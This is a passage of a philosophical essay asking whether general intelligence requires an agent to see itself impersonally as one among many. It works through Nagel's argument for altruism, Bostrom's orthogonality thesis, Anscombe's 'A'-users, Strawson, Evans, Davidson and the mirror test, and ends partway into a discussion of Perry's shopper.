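# Whether General Intelligence Requires Viewing Oneself Impersonally as One Agent Among Many

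## Nagel's argument and the view of oneself it starts from

People think about the world in two ways. Some thoughts depend on the thinker's own position and need words such as "I", "here" and "now", as when Ruth Adler thinks, "I am about to miss my train." Other thoughts don't depend on who has them, or where or when. Anyone, including Ruth, could think that a passenger called Ruth Adler, at the ticket machine at 8.14, is about to miss the train to Leeds. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel called these the personal and the impersonal standpoint. An agent that takes the impersonal standpoint towards itself sees itself as one agent among many.

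In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel based an account of ethics on this capacity. He argued that altruism is a requirement of reason, so people who give no weight to others' interests make a mistake in reasoning, much like accepting the premises of a proof but rejecting its conclusion. Nagel addresses the argument to people who already see themselves as one person among others who are equally real. Whether it also applies to other intelligent agents, including artificial ones, depends on whether being intelligent entails seeing oneself that way.

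### What Nagel set out to show

Nagel had worked on the thesis for about a decade. According to the preface, which also opens the Spanish edition, *La posibilidad del altruismo* (2020), he wrote a first version at Oxford in 1960 and a second at Harvard in 1963, where John Rawls supervised his dissertation. In a passage quoted in Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* (2013), Nagel describes pure altruism as the direct influence of one person's interest on another's actions, where the interest by itself gives the other a reason to act. By altruism he did not mean a feeling, such as a general fondness for the human race.

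With the word "direct", Nagel rejected a view of motivation that goes back to David Hume. On this view, a belief never moves anyone to act on its own. Every action also requires a desire, so if I help you, I must have a desire that helping you would satisfy. It follows that someone without such a desire has no reason to help, and no argument could show that person to be irrational. Nagel agreed that people who help usually want to help, but he denied that the desire must come first. He thought that seeing another person's need can give me a reason to help, and that my desire to help can result from seeing it.

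Nagel observed at the start of the book that a person can escape a requirement of reason by failing to meet its conditions. If the rule is that anyone who wants to be a lawyer should sit the entrance exam, it does not apply to people who do not want to be lawyers. One can try to back the rule with a more general one, but that rule will have conditions too. Nagel thought this series of rules had to end in a requirement that nobody could escape in this way, and he looked for it in how people conceive of themselves.

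### The form of a reason

Nagel held that reasons are general. If a fact gives one person a reason to do something, it does so under a principle that covers everybody. He put the principle into a formula, which comes to this:

*For every person p and every event A: if R(A), then p has a prima facie reason to promote A.*

Nagel identified the reason with the predicate R, a description that fits some events and not others. "Prima facie" means that other reasons may outweigh this one. "Promote" has a wide sense that covers both performing an action and doing something necessary for an action or outcome, such as buying a stamp to send a letter.

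Take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. A man phones a friend because the call will make her happy. What exactly is his reason? It might be this:

*R(A) = A will make someone happy.*

In that case the friendship is incidental. Had a call to a stranger produced as much happiness, he would have had as much reason to call the stranger. And since nothing in R refers to the man himself, anyone else who could bring the call about has a reason to do so as well. But the reason might instead be this:

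*R(A) = A will make p's friend happy.*

Here the letter p occurs in R, and logicians call the occurrence free because nothing within R determines whom p stands for. The words "for every person p" at the front of the whole formula let p stand for each person in turn. When p stands for the man, he has a reason to make the call. His neighbour has never met the woman it would cheer up, so when p stands for the neighbour, cheering her up gives the neighbour no reason to make it.

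Nagel called a reason subjective if its R contains a free p, and objective if it does not. Derek Parfit renamed these agent-relative and agent-neutral in 1984, and Nagel adopted the new names in 1986. The old names are slightly misleading because "subjective" suggests something imaginary. Korsgaard (1993) explains in *The Reasons We Can Share* that subjective reasons are real and take the same form for everyone, but they are "personal property", while objective reasons are "common property".

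The distinction matters because egoism passes the test of generality. An egoist can hold that everybody has a reason to do what serves his or her own interest (R(A) = A is in p's interest). This is as universal as the utilitarian principle that everybody has a reason to do whatever promotes well-being, no matter whose, which contains no p. So Nagel could not establish altruism just by showing that reasons are general. He needed an argument that reasons with a free p in them are not enough.

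### The model from prudence

He modeled it on prudence, people's concern for their own future, which he discussed for a whole part of the book before turning to other people. Suppose a woman is going to Italy in July and will have a reason to speak Italian there. Why should that move her to sign up for a class in January, when she has nobody to speak Italian to?

The Humean answer is that in January she already has a desire for July to go well. On Piper's account, Nagel answers that the reason was never confined to July. If R is true of her speaking Italian on the trip, then she has a reason to promote her speaking Italian on the trip, and enrolling in January promotes it. The date limits what she can usefully do, since an act cannot promote something that is already over, but it does not limit when the reason holds. Nagel called such reasons timeless, and a dated reason is the form a timeless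 reason takes at the moment of acting.

He then looked at the judgments people make about their reasons. In January the woman can say that she will have a reason to speak Italian, in July that she has one, and in October that she had one. These judgments are tensed. As Piper explains, a tenseless judgment states what they have in common, and it becomes tensed when one adds how the time in question relates to the time of speaking. Someone who makes the tenseless judgment takes up a standpoint of temporal neutrality, from which all stages of their life are equally real and equally part of it.

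An agent that accepts only dated reasons may know in January that it will be in Italy in July and will then have a reason to speak the language. But this knowledge does not motivate it, because a reason that holds in July is no reason for it in January. Piper points out that such an agent has no reason to prepare for anything, and no reason in July to regret that it did not prepare. Its practical judgments are at fault, even if all its beliefs about the future are true. It accepts that a fact justifies acting when it states the fact using "now", but not when it states the same fact without a tense. Nagel took this as a sign that the agent does not really regard itself as one person who lasts through time, and that its future is less real to it than its present.

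The diagnosis depends on how the agent thinks of itself. People who learn a language for a trip think of themselves as lasting from January to July. A person who thinks this way but accepts only dated reasons is, in Nagel's term, dissociated from part of his or her own life.

### From times to persons

Nagel's argument about other people also starts from something familiar. When a man is tormenting a stranger, someone may ask him how he would like it if a stranger did that to him. In Korsgaard's summary, he is meant to notice that he would resent it as well as dislike it. Resentment involves the thought that the tormentor has a reason to stop, simply because the victim dislikes what is happening. But to the imagined tormentor, he is just some person. If he still expects his dislike to count, he already believes that a person's dislike counts because it is a person's, and so his own victim's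 dislike counts too.

The formal argument parallels the one about time. A personal judgment divides into an impersonal judgment and a statement of who is speaking. Piper's example is "I need a laptop", which divides into "Piper needs a laptop" and "I am Piper". Nagel called the second statement the basic personal premise. It locates the speaker among persons, as "it is now July" locates the present among times. Without it, the judgment is made from the impersonal standpoint, which, in Nagel's words, "provides a view of the world without giving one's location in it" (quoted in William Thomas, *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, 2026). Nagel thought that adding the location back greatly changes how one conceives the world but not what one takes to be the case in it.

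He attached a strong condition to this, that it must be possible to describe every feature of one's own situation and experience from the impersonal standpoint without losing any content. In the passage that Piper quotes, Nagel asked only for a conception of other persons like oneself, and added in brackets that one need not believe there are any. A sole survivor on an empty planet could therefore meet the condition by thinking of herself as a person, a kind of thing that others could also be.

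Nagel's argument next uses the idea of motivational content, which he defined as "the acceptance of a justification for doing or wanting something". He held that first-person judgments about what one has reason to do contain it. When I judge that I have a reason to do something, I accept a justification for doing it, as well as recording a fact about myself. If I then act, this acceptance is enough to explain why. But I may not act, as when I accept that I have a reason to get up yet still stay in bed.

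To test whether the impersonal version of such a judgment also has motivational content, Nagel uses a case, quoted by Piper, in which someone called T. N. has gouty toes and a man is about to tread on them. T. N. has a reason to move his foot. If I am T. N. and think "I have a reason to move my foot", I accept a justification for moving it. Removing the premise "I am T. N." leaves the judgment that T. N. has a reason to move his foot. Either that judgment still includes some acceptance of a justification, or the acceptance depended entirely on the premise.

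Suppose I accepted a justification only once I added the premise that the person in question is me. That premise adds nothing to the justification, because the impersonal judgment already includes the toes, the gout and the approaching heel. I would therefore accept a justification when I think of the case as mine, but none when I think of exactly the same case impersonally. Nagel called this practical solipsism. Unlike an ordinary solipsist, who believes that no mind exists but his own, a practical solipsist may hold the usual beliefs about other minds. But when he judges what to do, he treats himself as more real than everyone else, because his judgments about himself lose something essential as soon as he thinks of himself as a person like others. This is another dissociation, between the personal and impersonal standpoints rather than between one time and another.

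The remaining question is which reasons an agent can accept without ending up there. One candidate is a subjective reason such as "Piper has reason to promote her interests", which rests on the principle that each person has reason to promote his or her own interests. As Piper explains, from the impersonal standpoint this justifies something for Piper but nothing for the person making the judgment, who is merely someone from that standpoint. To get a justification for doing anything oneself, one has to add "and I am Piper", the premise that the impersonal standpoint leaves out. The general principle has the same problem, because it gives each person a separate justification, and one still has to know which person one is to know which justification is one's own.

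An objective reason has no such gap. Whoever judges that everyone has a reason to keep T. N.'s toes from being hurt has accepted a justification for wanting this, and for acting on it if the chance arises. The man with the heel has the reason, and so do T. N. and a bystander who could shout. Such reasons transfer "across the gap between persons", a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

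Nagel concluded that all acceptable reasons are objective, and that a subjective reason is legitimate only if it can be derived from an objective one. For example, it might be best for everyone if people mostly looked after their own friends. Each person would then have a reason to look after his or her own friends, derived from a reason that everyone shares. If subjective reasons have no independent standing, altruism follows, because another person's interest gives me a reason on the same terms as my own. Nagel weakened his conclusion in 1978 and later gave up the argument, after objections from the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon.

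### Where the view of oneself comes in

Nagel's argument has two halves. In one, he claims that a judgment about a subjective reason, made from the impersonal standpoint, has no motivational content for the agent who makes it. He could claim this of any agent. The other half concerns what is wrong with an agent that accepts a justification when it is stated with the word "I" but not when it is stated without it. Only this half presupposes that the agent sees itself as one among others who are equally real.

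Without that presupposition, nothing is wrong. An agent whose only practical outlook is its own might think "I have a reason to move my foot" and move it. It may also know, as it knows the height of a mountain, that T. N. has a reason to move his foot, but that judgment does not lead it to act. The agent never took the impersonal description to be a full account of its own situation, except for which person in it the agent is. It has no standpoint from which it is merely someone, so it cannot be dissociated from one.

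For this reason, Korsgaard states the conclusion conditionally. If the argument works, it shows what people must accept to act consistently with seeing themselves as one person among others, all equally real. Piper likewise remarks that Nagel strictly needs only a claim about people who accept an impersonal standpoint on themselves. Nagel acknowledged this dependence on the first page of the book, where he wrote that altruism depends on recognising the reality of other persons and on the equivalent capacity to regard oneself as merely one individual among many. In a later book, *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he allowed that only a being with a general capacity to form an objective view of what it should do has reasons at all. He wrote that there is nothing cockroaches should do if they cannot think about what they should do.

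Near the end of *The Possibility of Altruism*, in words that William Thomas quotes, Nagel described the recognition of oneself as one person among others as "presumably universal". He had set out to find a requirement that nobody could escape by failing its conditions, but this one applies only to those who recognize themselves in this way. He therefore needs the presumption that everybody does. It is reasonable for human beings, at least as a start, because people learn early that they have a name, that others can see them, and that "I" means someone else when another person says it. The presumption doesn't cover minds in general, which Nagel, writing about human motivation in the 1960s, had no reason to consider. The view may also have parts, such as a model of the world that includes oneself and the knowledge of which individual in it one is, that occur together in people but need not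 do so in other minds.

### The orthogonality thesis

Others have asked about minds in general, and the best-known answer conflicts with Nagel's view. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that in principle almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples include an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one whose only final goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi. According to the thesis, such a system might never come to care about anything else, however intelligent it was.

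If Nagel is right and intelligence brings with it the view of oneself as one among many, then the sand-counter example is doubtful, because the agent would come to see that the interests of others give it reasons and would be able to act on them. Bostrom anticipated objections of this kind. The orthogonality thesis fits best with Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate, but Bostrom pointed out that it could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do. High intelligence might not involve acquiring the motivating beliefs. Or someone might build a system so alien that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

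Nagel's argument presupposes that an agent sees itself as one among others. This presupposition matters most if intelligence does not bring the motivating beliefs. The argument does not apply to an agent that lacks this view of itself. Such an agent makes no mistake that Nagel could point to, and it could count sand forever without inconsistency. If such agents can be highly intelligent, the argument does not threaten the orthogonality thesis, even if every step in it is sound.

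An agent that does have the view provides a test of the argument. Nagel's reasons are prima facie, so one such agent ignoring everyone else on one occasion would prove little. A strong desire to count sand might have outweighed those reasons, as Bostrom's remark about overriding desires allows. But if there were many such agents, and they clearly saw themselves as some agents among many yet never gave the interests of others any weight, it would be hard to keep believing that the view can motivate whoever holds it, though Nagel could still call them irrational.

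Bostrom answered the charge of irrationality with an example from Parfit that, like Nagel's chapters on prudence, concerns how a person regards his own future. A man cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday, so he will choose agony on Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Bostrom took no side on whether this is irrational, but said it need not be unintelligent, since the man might predict, plan and fit means to ends flawlessly. Bostrom could say the same of an agent with no concern for other people. Nagel's claim is about what reason requires, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about intelligence, which Bostrom deliberately distinguished from reason.

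### General intelligence and three senses of "requires"

General intelligence here means competence at reaching goals across many domains. This is close to Bostrom's definition of intelligence, which is roughly skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", but it puts more weight on the breadth of what the agent can do. An agent that can run a business, repair a pump and learn a language is generally intelligent, whatever it wants and however it treats people, while a program that only plays chess is not, even if it plays better than any human. The definition leaves out moral insight and sensitivity to reasons because including them would make something like Nagel's view a requirement by definition, and we would learn nothing about which agents are possible.

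That general intelligence "requires" the view can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

The claim that general intelligence requires this view of oneself can mean that, in principle, no agent of any design could be competent across many domains without seeing itself as one among others. One coherent counterexample would refute this, even a design too slow or wasteful to build. On this reading, the claim bears most directly on the orthogonality thesis, which is also about what is possible in principle. If the claim were true, and Nagel were right about what the view does to an agent, the interests of others would give every possible generally intelligent agent a reason to act.

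A more modest claim is that the view is necessary for high competence in a world that contains other agents. An agent without it might manage alone, or at a low level among others, but be unable to improve beyond a certain point when dealing with agents that predict it, bargain with it and form opinions of it. Refuting this claim would require an agent that lacks the view and does as well among other agents as those that have it. An agent that succeeds alone would not be enough. If the claim held, the orthogonality thesis could still be true of solitary agents and of less capable ones.

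The claim may instead be only that the methods people use to train capable systems tend to produce the view as well. This could be true even if competence did not require the view. For instance, a system that learns from human writing learns from people who nearly all think of themselves as one person among others, and it might pick up the habit from them. This claim has to be tested on actual systems, because a thought experiment cannot settle it. Confirming it would not refute the orthogonality thesis, since a combination of intelligence and goals can be possible but rare. It would help predict which agents to expect, and so how often they will hold the view that Nagel's argument starts from.

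## What it is to see oneself as one agent among many

The view of oneself as one agent among many has four components:

- *Inclusion*: the agent's model of the world contains the thing that the agent in fact is.
- *Identification*: the agent takes that thing in its model to be itself, as in "I am that one".
- *Parity*: the agent describes itself and other agents with the same concepts, as things of one kind.
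- *Practical acceptance*: a judgment about what someone has reason to do, made from the impersonal standpoint, can by itself move the agent.

Suppose a nurse called Ines Duarte is reading next month's rota for her ward. It lists twelve nurses, and she is one of them, so the picture of the ward she forms from it includes her. She knows that she is the I. Duarte on the fourth line. She thinks of all twelve as people who get tired and would like a Sunday off. When she notices a line with nine night shifts in a row, she judges that whoever has those shifts has good reason to get the rota changed, and she rings the ward manager before checking whose line it is.

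Nagel's argument depends on all four components. In Piper's laptop example, the impersonal judgment requires inclusion, and the premise "I am Piper" expresses identification. Without parity, the "someone" in an impersonal judgment would not cover the agent itself, and the agent could accept a justification in its own case and refuse one in yours without treating like cases differently. Practical acceptance concerns how a judgment affects the agent, while the other three components concern how the agent describes the world. Nagel held that an agent with only those three would be dissociated. The main dispute about where his argument leads is whether practical acceptance follows from the other components, and the definitions don't settle it.

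### How the components come apart

Identification and parity both require inclusion, because an agent cannot pick itself out or describe itself in a model that omits it. The three are otherwise independent. For example, a program that manages a data centre's power supply may list ten thousand computers, including the one it runs on. This program has inclusion but neither identification nor parity, since it treats that computer as one more load on the supply and has no concept of an agent.

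A robot vacuum cleaner goes a step further. It has a simple form of identification, because its map of the flat includes a marker for its own position, which it updates from the turning of its wheels and uses to steer. But a cat appears on the map only as an obstacle, not as another thing trying to get somewhere, so the robot lacks parity.

Oedipus had parity but lacked identification. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts two reports about him: he knew that the slayer of Laius would meet a terrible fate, but for a long time he did not know that he himself would, because he did not know that he was the slayer. He thought of the slayer as a man like himself. He also knew that he was the king of Thebes, so his picture of the world contained the same man twice, and he recognised himself in only one place. Similarly, the philosopher John Perry's shopper follows a trail of spilt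 sugar round a supermarket before realising that he is the one with the torn sack. Identification can therefore be partial, since an agent may recognise itself under one description but not under another.

Parity varies too, because an agent can apply some concepts to both itself and other agents, and other concepts only to itself. The robot's map, for example, gives coordinates to both the robot and the cat. Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, described a much stronger form. To understand that there are other people, he argued, I have to conceive of experiences that are not mine, and for this I need a general idea of a subject of experience and must count myself as one instance of it. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he warned that if I only extend what I feel into your body, I get the idea of my feeling something in your body, not of your feeling it. I have to generalise the idea of a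 point of view and regard my own as one of many. Nagel compared this to a conception of space in which no point is privileged as the centre. His argument about altruism needs parity at least about reasons, because the agent must think of both itself and others as things that can have reasons to act.

### A chess program, Anscombe's "A"-users and a chimpanzee

A chess program records the positions of both sides' pieces and whose turn it is. To choose a move, a typical program works out how each side would reply to the other, several moves deep. It applies the same rules to both sides and scores positions for both on the same scale, with plus and minus reversed. This looks like a model of two players, one of which is the program.

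The parity is real but thin, in that White and Black each have moves available and can do well or badly. Identification is more doubtful, because a program can find the best move for whichever side is to play without marking either player as itself. This is how one program can play a whole game against itself. Inclusion depends on which world is meant. If the game is the whole world, the program is in it, as White. But the program is also a process on a computer that someone can copy or switch off, and nothing on the board represents that. Practical acceptance is plainly missing, because the program repeatedly works out Black's best move but uses the result only to beat Black.

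The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe invented a harder case in her paper "The First Person" (1975). Wiseman's *What am I and What am I doing?* quotes the passage at length. Everyone in an imaginary society has two names. One is a letter from B to Z, which people wear on their backs and at the top of their chests, where they cannot see it. The other is "A" for everybody, and it is on the inside of the wrist. People use the letters from B to Z to report what others do, and "A" to report what they do themselves. When B says "A opened the gate", the report is true if and only if B opened the gate.

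So "A" follows the rule that philosophers commonly give for "I", which is that the word refers to whoever produces it. Yet Anscombe argued that these people might have no self-consciousness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) explains the point, B may report his own actions without thinking of them as things that he himself is doing. He may treat himself just as he treats anyone else. In B this is a sign that he lacks identification, though it could pass for perfect impartiality. He does have inclusion, and a more thorough parity than most people have.

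Wiseman points out that B's reports come from observation. B sees a wrist marked "A" on the latch and says that A is opening the gate. In her book *Intention*, Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observation. A woman opening a gate does not find this out by watching her hand. Heal, in *Pragmatism and Anscombe on the First Person*, describes self-consciousness in Anscombe's sense as the ability to speak for ourselves and say how things are with us, and B's reports on A do not amount to that.

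Anscombe drew a more radical conclusion, that "I" does not refer to anything. Most commentators reject it, among them Noonan, who in *The First Person and "The First Person"* classes "I" with "here" and "now" as a word that refers automatically. Garret (1994), in *Anscombe and the First Person*, grants that reference alone cannot explain why judgments with "I" express self-consciousness, but regards it as an indispensable part of the account of "I". Whether or not Anscombe was right about reference, the "A"-users support the point that reference is not enough, since a speaker can follow the rule for "I" perfectly and still not think of anything as himself.

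One might try to repair the rule by saying that "I" is the word each person uses to refer to herself *as herself*. Anscombe objected that nobody could understand "as herself" without already understanding "I". The definition of identification is circular in the same way, because it says that the agent takes something to be "itself".

The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans suggested a way round this by modelling "I" on "here". My idea of here is tied to certain ways of getting information about a place, such as looking round, and of acting in it. My idea of myself is likewise tied to particular sources of information and to what I do. On this model, an agent identifies with something in its world to the extent that its own senses and memory feed directly into its description of that thing, and the description directly guides its actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites George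 Bealer's argument that self-consciousness cannot be defined by function. Even if Bealer is right, Evans's model gives us something to look for in an agent that cannot tell us about itself, or whose reports we have reason to doubt.

Chimpanzees at first react to their reflection as if it were another chimpanzee, but later they use the mirror to groom places they cannot otherwise see. In 1970 the American psychologist Gordon Gallup anaesthetised chimpanzees that were used to mirrors and put a red mark on a part of the face that they could see only by reflection. When they woke and saw the mark, they touched it. Monkeys do not pass this test. Human infants begin to pass it at around 15 to 18 months, and most do so by 24 months.

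Gallup took passing the mirror test as a mark of self-awareness. On this view, the chimpanzee identifies itself with the animal in the mirror and thinks, in effect, "that one is me". The psychologist Cecilia Heyes gave a more modest reading in 1994. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that the animal only has to distinguish new ways of getting feedback about its body from other things it senses, and use that feedback to guide its movements. Similarly, a driver can reverse well using a camera screen without thinking about who is on the screen. Critics reply that this leaves it unclear why passing the test seems to go with shame and embarrassment, which involve some thought of oneself. Their reply is strongest for children, in whom such feelings are easier to recognise, while the matter is unsettled for other animals.

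Even on Gallup's reading, the mirror test concerns whether an animal identifies its reflection as itself. A chimpanzee that takes its reflection first for another chimpanzee and then for itself may class its own body with other bodies, but it need not think of other chimpanzees as having a view of the world, or of itself as one more creature that has one. Experiments on whether animals can track their own uncertainty don't test for this way of thinking either. In a common design, the animal can sort a stimulus into one of two categories, which earns the largest reward if correct and nothing if wrong, or decline to answer for a smaller reward. Some birds, dolphins and monkeys decline in a way that suggests they can tell when they are unsure. Sceptics suspect that these animals have merely learned a third category for stimuli that fall in between. But even if the animals do monitor their own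 confidence, they could do so without any idea that another animal might be confident or unsure.

### What the view is easily confused with

None of the four definitions mentions feeling, so an agent could in principle meet them all without being conscious. Being conscious doesn't guarantee the view either, because an animal can be in pain without having any concept of itself. Some philosophers see a closer link and hold higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious only if its subject represents itself as being in that state. This would give every conscious creature a form of identification, though still not parity. A common objection is that infants and many animals seem conscious but seem unable to represent themselves in this way. Consciousness does affect the form that parity can take. Nagel explained parity in terms of subjects of experience, and an agent without experiences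 could not truthfully count itself as such a subject. It could still count itself as an agent, something that has aims and acts on them.

Empathy is also different from seeing oneself as one agent among many. Piper describes a person who feels strong sympathy for others but thinks of herself as "me" and of everyone else as "someone". When she hears that someone ought to call an ambulance, it does not occur to her that "someone" includes her. She is not a solipsist, since other people are as real to her as she is. She connects with them through emotion, but has never applied to herself the general description that applies to them.

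An agent can also be impartial without seeing itself as one among many. A program that allocates vaccines strictly by medical need gives everybody's health equal weight but may have no model of itself. A ruthless negotiator, by contrast, may know exactly how she looks to the other side and regard herself as one bargainer among several, with the same sorts of fears and ambitions as the rest, yet care only about her own share. She has inclusion, identification and parity. Nagel and his critics disagree about whether caring only about her own share is a mistake.

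Whether skill at predicting others involves parity depends on how the agent does it. According to the "theory-theory", humans predict each other with an implicit theory of how beliefs and desires produce behaviour, and understand themselves by applying the same theory to themselves. Anyone who predicts in this way has parity. According to the rival account, we simulate others by working out what we would do in their situation, which at least treats them as similar to ourselves. But an insurer can predict next year's road accidents from statistics without considering what any driver wants, and a machine might predict individuals in much the same way.

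Finally, an agent can see itself as one among many without consciously thinking about itself. In *Sociality and solitude*, Velleman (2013) describes a similar view, which he calls an "objective self-conception", in which I represent myself as an inhabitant of the world who is thinking this very thought. He holds that only persons have it and that it is mostly implicit. On the rare occasions when he wears a suit, he doesn't think about it as he crosses the street, but he walks more slowly and squares his shoulders because his idea of himself crossing the street includes the suit. When he forgets the suit, his idea of himself no longer includes it, and he sits down on damp grass.

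### Does thinking about oneself already involve others?

Several philosophers have argued that thinking about oneself requires parity, and that any creature able to think about its own mind must already be able to think about other minds. If they are right, the robot and the chimpanzee lack parity only because they do not really have thoughts about themselves.

The best-known argument comes from P. F. Strawson's *Individuals* (1959). He directed it against Descartes's picture of the self as a purely mental thing, and against the traditional view that I learn what pain is from my own case and then infer by analogy that you are in pain when you wince. Its steps are roughly these:

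1. A predicate such as "is in pain" makes sense only if there is a range of distinguishable individuals to which one could meaningfully apply it, whether or not it would be true of them.
2. When I think that I am in pain, I apply this predicate to one individual.
3. So I can ascribe pain to myself only if I can also ascribe it to others.
4. I can ascribe pain to others only if I can pick them out.
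5. I could not pick them out if they were nothing more than subjects of experience, because I would have no way of telling one such subject from another.
6. So the others to whom I can ascribe pain are persons, which have bodies as well as minds.

In *Strawson's Argument against the Cartesian Thesis*, Latta quotes Strawson's own summary of the third to fifth steps. Strawson went on to argue that other people's behaviour is a criterion for ascribing mental states to them, not just a sign from which we guess at those states, and that a self-conscious being must therefore have knowledge of other minds.

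Parity enters at the third step, whose meaning is open to dispute. Strawson remarked in a footnote that his main point was purely logical. A lecture handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003) objects that the claim is then "much weaker than it sounds", because to apply any property to one thing, including the property of being a teapot, you must be prepared to apply it to other things. This is a serious objection if the aim is to prove that other minds exist. But the weak claim is nearly enough for parity, which concerns the concepts an agent uses, because a concept of pain that could apply only to me would not be a general concept of pain.

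An agent can more easily be an exception to the second step. Strawson's argument covers only agents that ascribe states to themselves, and not every agent that responds to its own states does this. A robot with a low battery, for example, may return to its charger because a number has fallen below a threshold, without applying any predicate to itself.

Evans's generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), helps to mark the difference. According to the constraint, a thinker can reuse the ideas and concepts that make up her thoughts, so anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. If Ines can think "I am in pain" and "Tom is late", she can also think "Tom is in pain" and "I am late". She can think about herself whatever she can think about Tom, for instance that she is one of twelve nurses on the ward and that the manager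 underestimates her. Being able to think about herself in these ways takes her closer to the impersonal standpoint. The robot's battery reading fails the constraint, because nothing in the robot lets it combine "low" with an idea of another robot.

In *Selves and Others*, Dow builds on a requirement of this kind to defend the stronger thesis that awareness of oneself and awareness of others depend on each other. He opposes the traditional view that one could be aware of oneself without ever having been aware of anyone like oneself.

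The American philosopher Donald Davidson used a different argument, which he called triangulation, to connect self-consciousness with knowledge of other minds. He asked what makes a thought about one thing and not another. When a child looks at a dog and says "dog", the dog is among the causes of what she says, but so are the light coming from it and the pattern on her retina. Nothing in her response alone picks out the dog as what she means. If a parent also responds to the dog, and the child and parent respond to each other, their two lines of response cross at the dog. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Davidson held that one point of view is not enough to locate the cause of a thought. He concluded that a creature has thoughts with definite content only if it has communicated with another. Self-conscious creatures know what they think, so, on his view, they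 must also know that there are other minds.

The last step is the weakest. If Davidson is right about content, a thinker can exist only if someone else does or once did. But the content of her thoughts could depend on other people without her knowing it, just as her immunity to a disease could come from a vaccination she has forgotten.

All these arguments start from the fact that we think in a certain way and infer what must be true for us to be able to think that way. Philosophers call them transcendental arguments, and in 1968 Barry Stroud raised a general worry about them. Such an argument may show that we must *believe* there are other minds to think as we do. To show that other minds exist, it needs a further premise connecting what we must believe with what is true, and anyone who doubted the conclusion would doubt that premise too. This worry damages Strawson's and Davidson's claims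 about knowledge. It does much less damage to the case for parity, because parity is a feature of how an agent thinks and would be present even if the agent were wrong about who else exists.

A more troublesome reply for altruism is that someone can be able to apply a concept to others without believing that it applies to anyone else, let alone that they matter. Suppose a woman playing an online game is convinced that all the other players are bots. She knows what it would be for them to be people, and if asked whether a bot could be disappointed, she would understand the question and answer no. Her case is consistent with Strawson's and Evans's arguments, and at this point with Nagel's, since he required only the concept of other persons. But if the other players are in fact people, she will do nothing for them until she changes her mind, and the arguments about concepts give her no reason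 to change it.

The arguments also assume an agent that has thoughts about its own mind, so they would make parity part of general intelligence only if intelligence brought such thoughts with it. Sydney Shoemaker argued that rationality does bring them, because a rational creature sometimes has to investigate which of its beliefs to give up, and for this it needs beliefs about what it believes. Hilary Kornblith answered that animals revise their beliefs in response to evidence without reflecting on them. He also asked how a second layer of beliefs could help if the first did not respond to reasons. Shoemaker can be defended on the ground that he meant only an important class of cases, those in which a thinker deliberately investigates a question. An agent competent in many fields would surely meet such cases. But it might mark an entry in its database as unreliable and check it against new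 evidence without thinking "I believe this", so it remains unproved that intelligence brings thoughts about one's own mind.

### A machine that says "I"

Suppose a machine prints "I have finished the report" when, and only when, it has finished the report. If it finds out what it has done by reading a log of its actions, as it would read any other machine's log, then its correct use of "I" is no more evidence of self-consciousness than the correct use of "A" by Anscombe's people.

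When a machine writes in the voice of a character, it may be unclear what its "I" refers to. Human uses of "I" can raise a similar doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a driver at a petrol station who points to his car and says "I'm empty". Another example is a note reading "I am not here now" that someone leaves on the door of a colleague who is off sick, where "I" seems to mean the colleague. Velleman reports that computer scientists trying to build programs that could pass for human in conversation found that a program needs a coherent persona, and therefore a third-person model of the individual it imitates. He suggests that people are likewise guided by a representation of who they are. But Ines's model of Ines is a model of the thing that has it. A program whose model describes a retired teacher from Leeds has a detailed model of somebody, perhaps described with the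 same concepts as everybody else, and may have no model of itself. In that case it lacks inclusion, however well it plays the part.

As a rough test, Velleman imagines a parrot that can answer follow-up questions on any subject. He thinks a request to speak up would stump it, because it would have to conceive of itself as the speaker whom the request is about. Complying with one such request would prove little, since an engineer could connect the words "speak up" to a machine's volume control. A machine that handled many unforeseen requests about its own conduct would provide better evidence of identification, and researchers have devised some tests of this type for language models.

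Strawson's and Evans's arguments cannot settle whether the machine is self-conscious. They do imply that if "I am unsure" expresses a thought in which the machine applies the concept of being unsure to itself, it can apply the same concept to you. If the sentence expresses no such thought, nothing about parity follows from the machine's use of "I". Davidson would first ask whether the machine's words have any content of their own. His answer would depend on whether the machine had ever responded to the same things as someone else while the two responded to each other, and reading alone would not meet that condition.

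A machine could also acquire parity without a concept of itself. Peter Carruthers and others have proposed that human self-consciousness develops when we turn our ability to understand other people on ourselves. A system that learns from human writing might develop only the ability to understand others. The writing uses the same verbs with "I", "she" and "the customer", and the system learns to do the same. It could end up with a rich common vocabulary for agents of every kind and still have nothing that marks one of those agents as itself.

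## Whether action needs an "I", a view from outside, or both

Philosophers have imagined two kinds of agent to find out what an agent needs in order to act. One has a complete impersonal picture of the world, including itself, but doesn't know which thing in the picture it is. The other has many thoughts about itself as "I" but can't recognise itself in any description that other people might give of it. Both lack identification, the thought "I am that one".

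### Perry's shopper and Lewis's gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes following a trail of spilt sugar while shopping, not realizing that it came from his own cart. He believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Cohen (2008) notes in *Perry*, a lecture handout, that this belief did not lead him to rearrange his cart. To do that, he had to think "I am making a mess".

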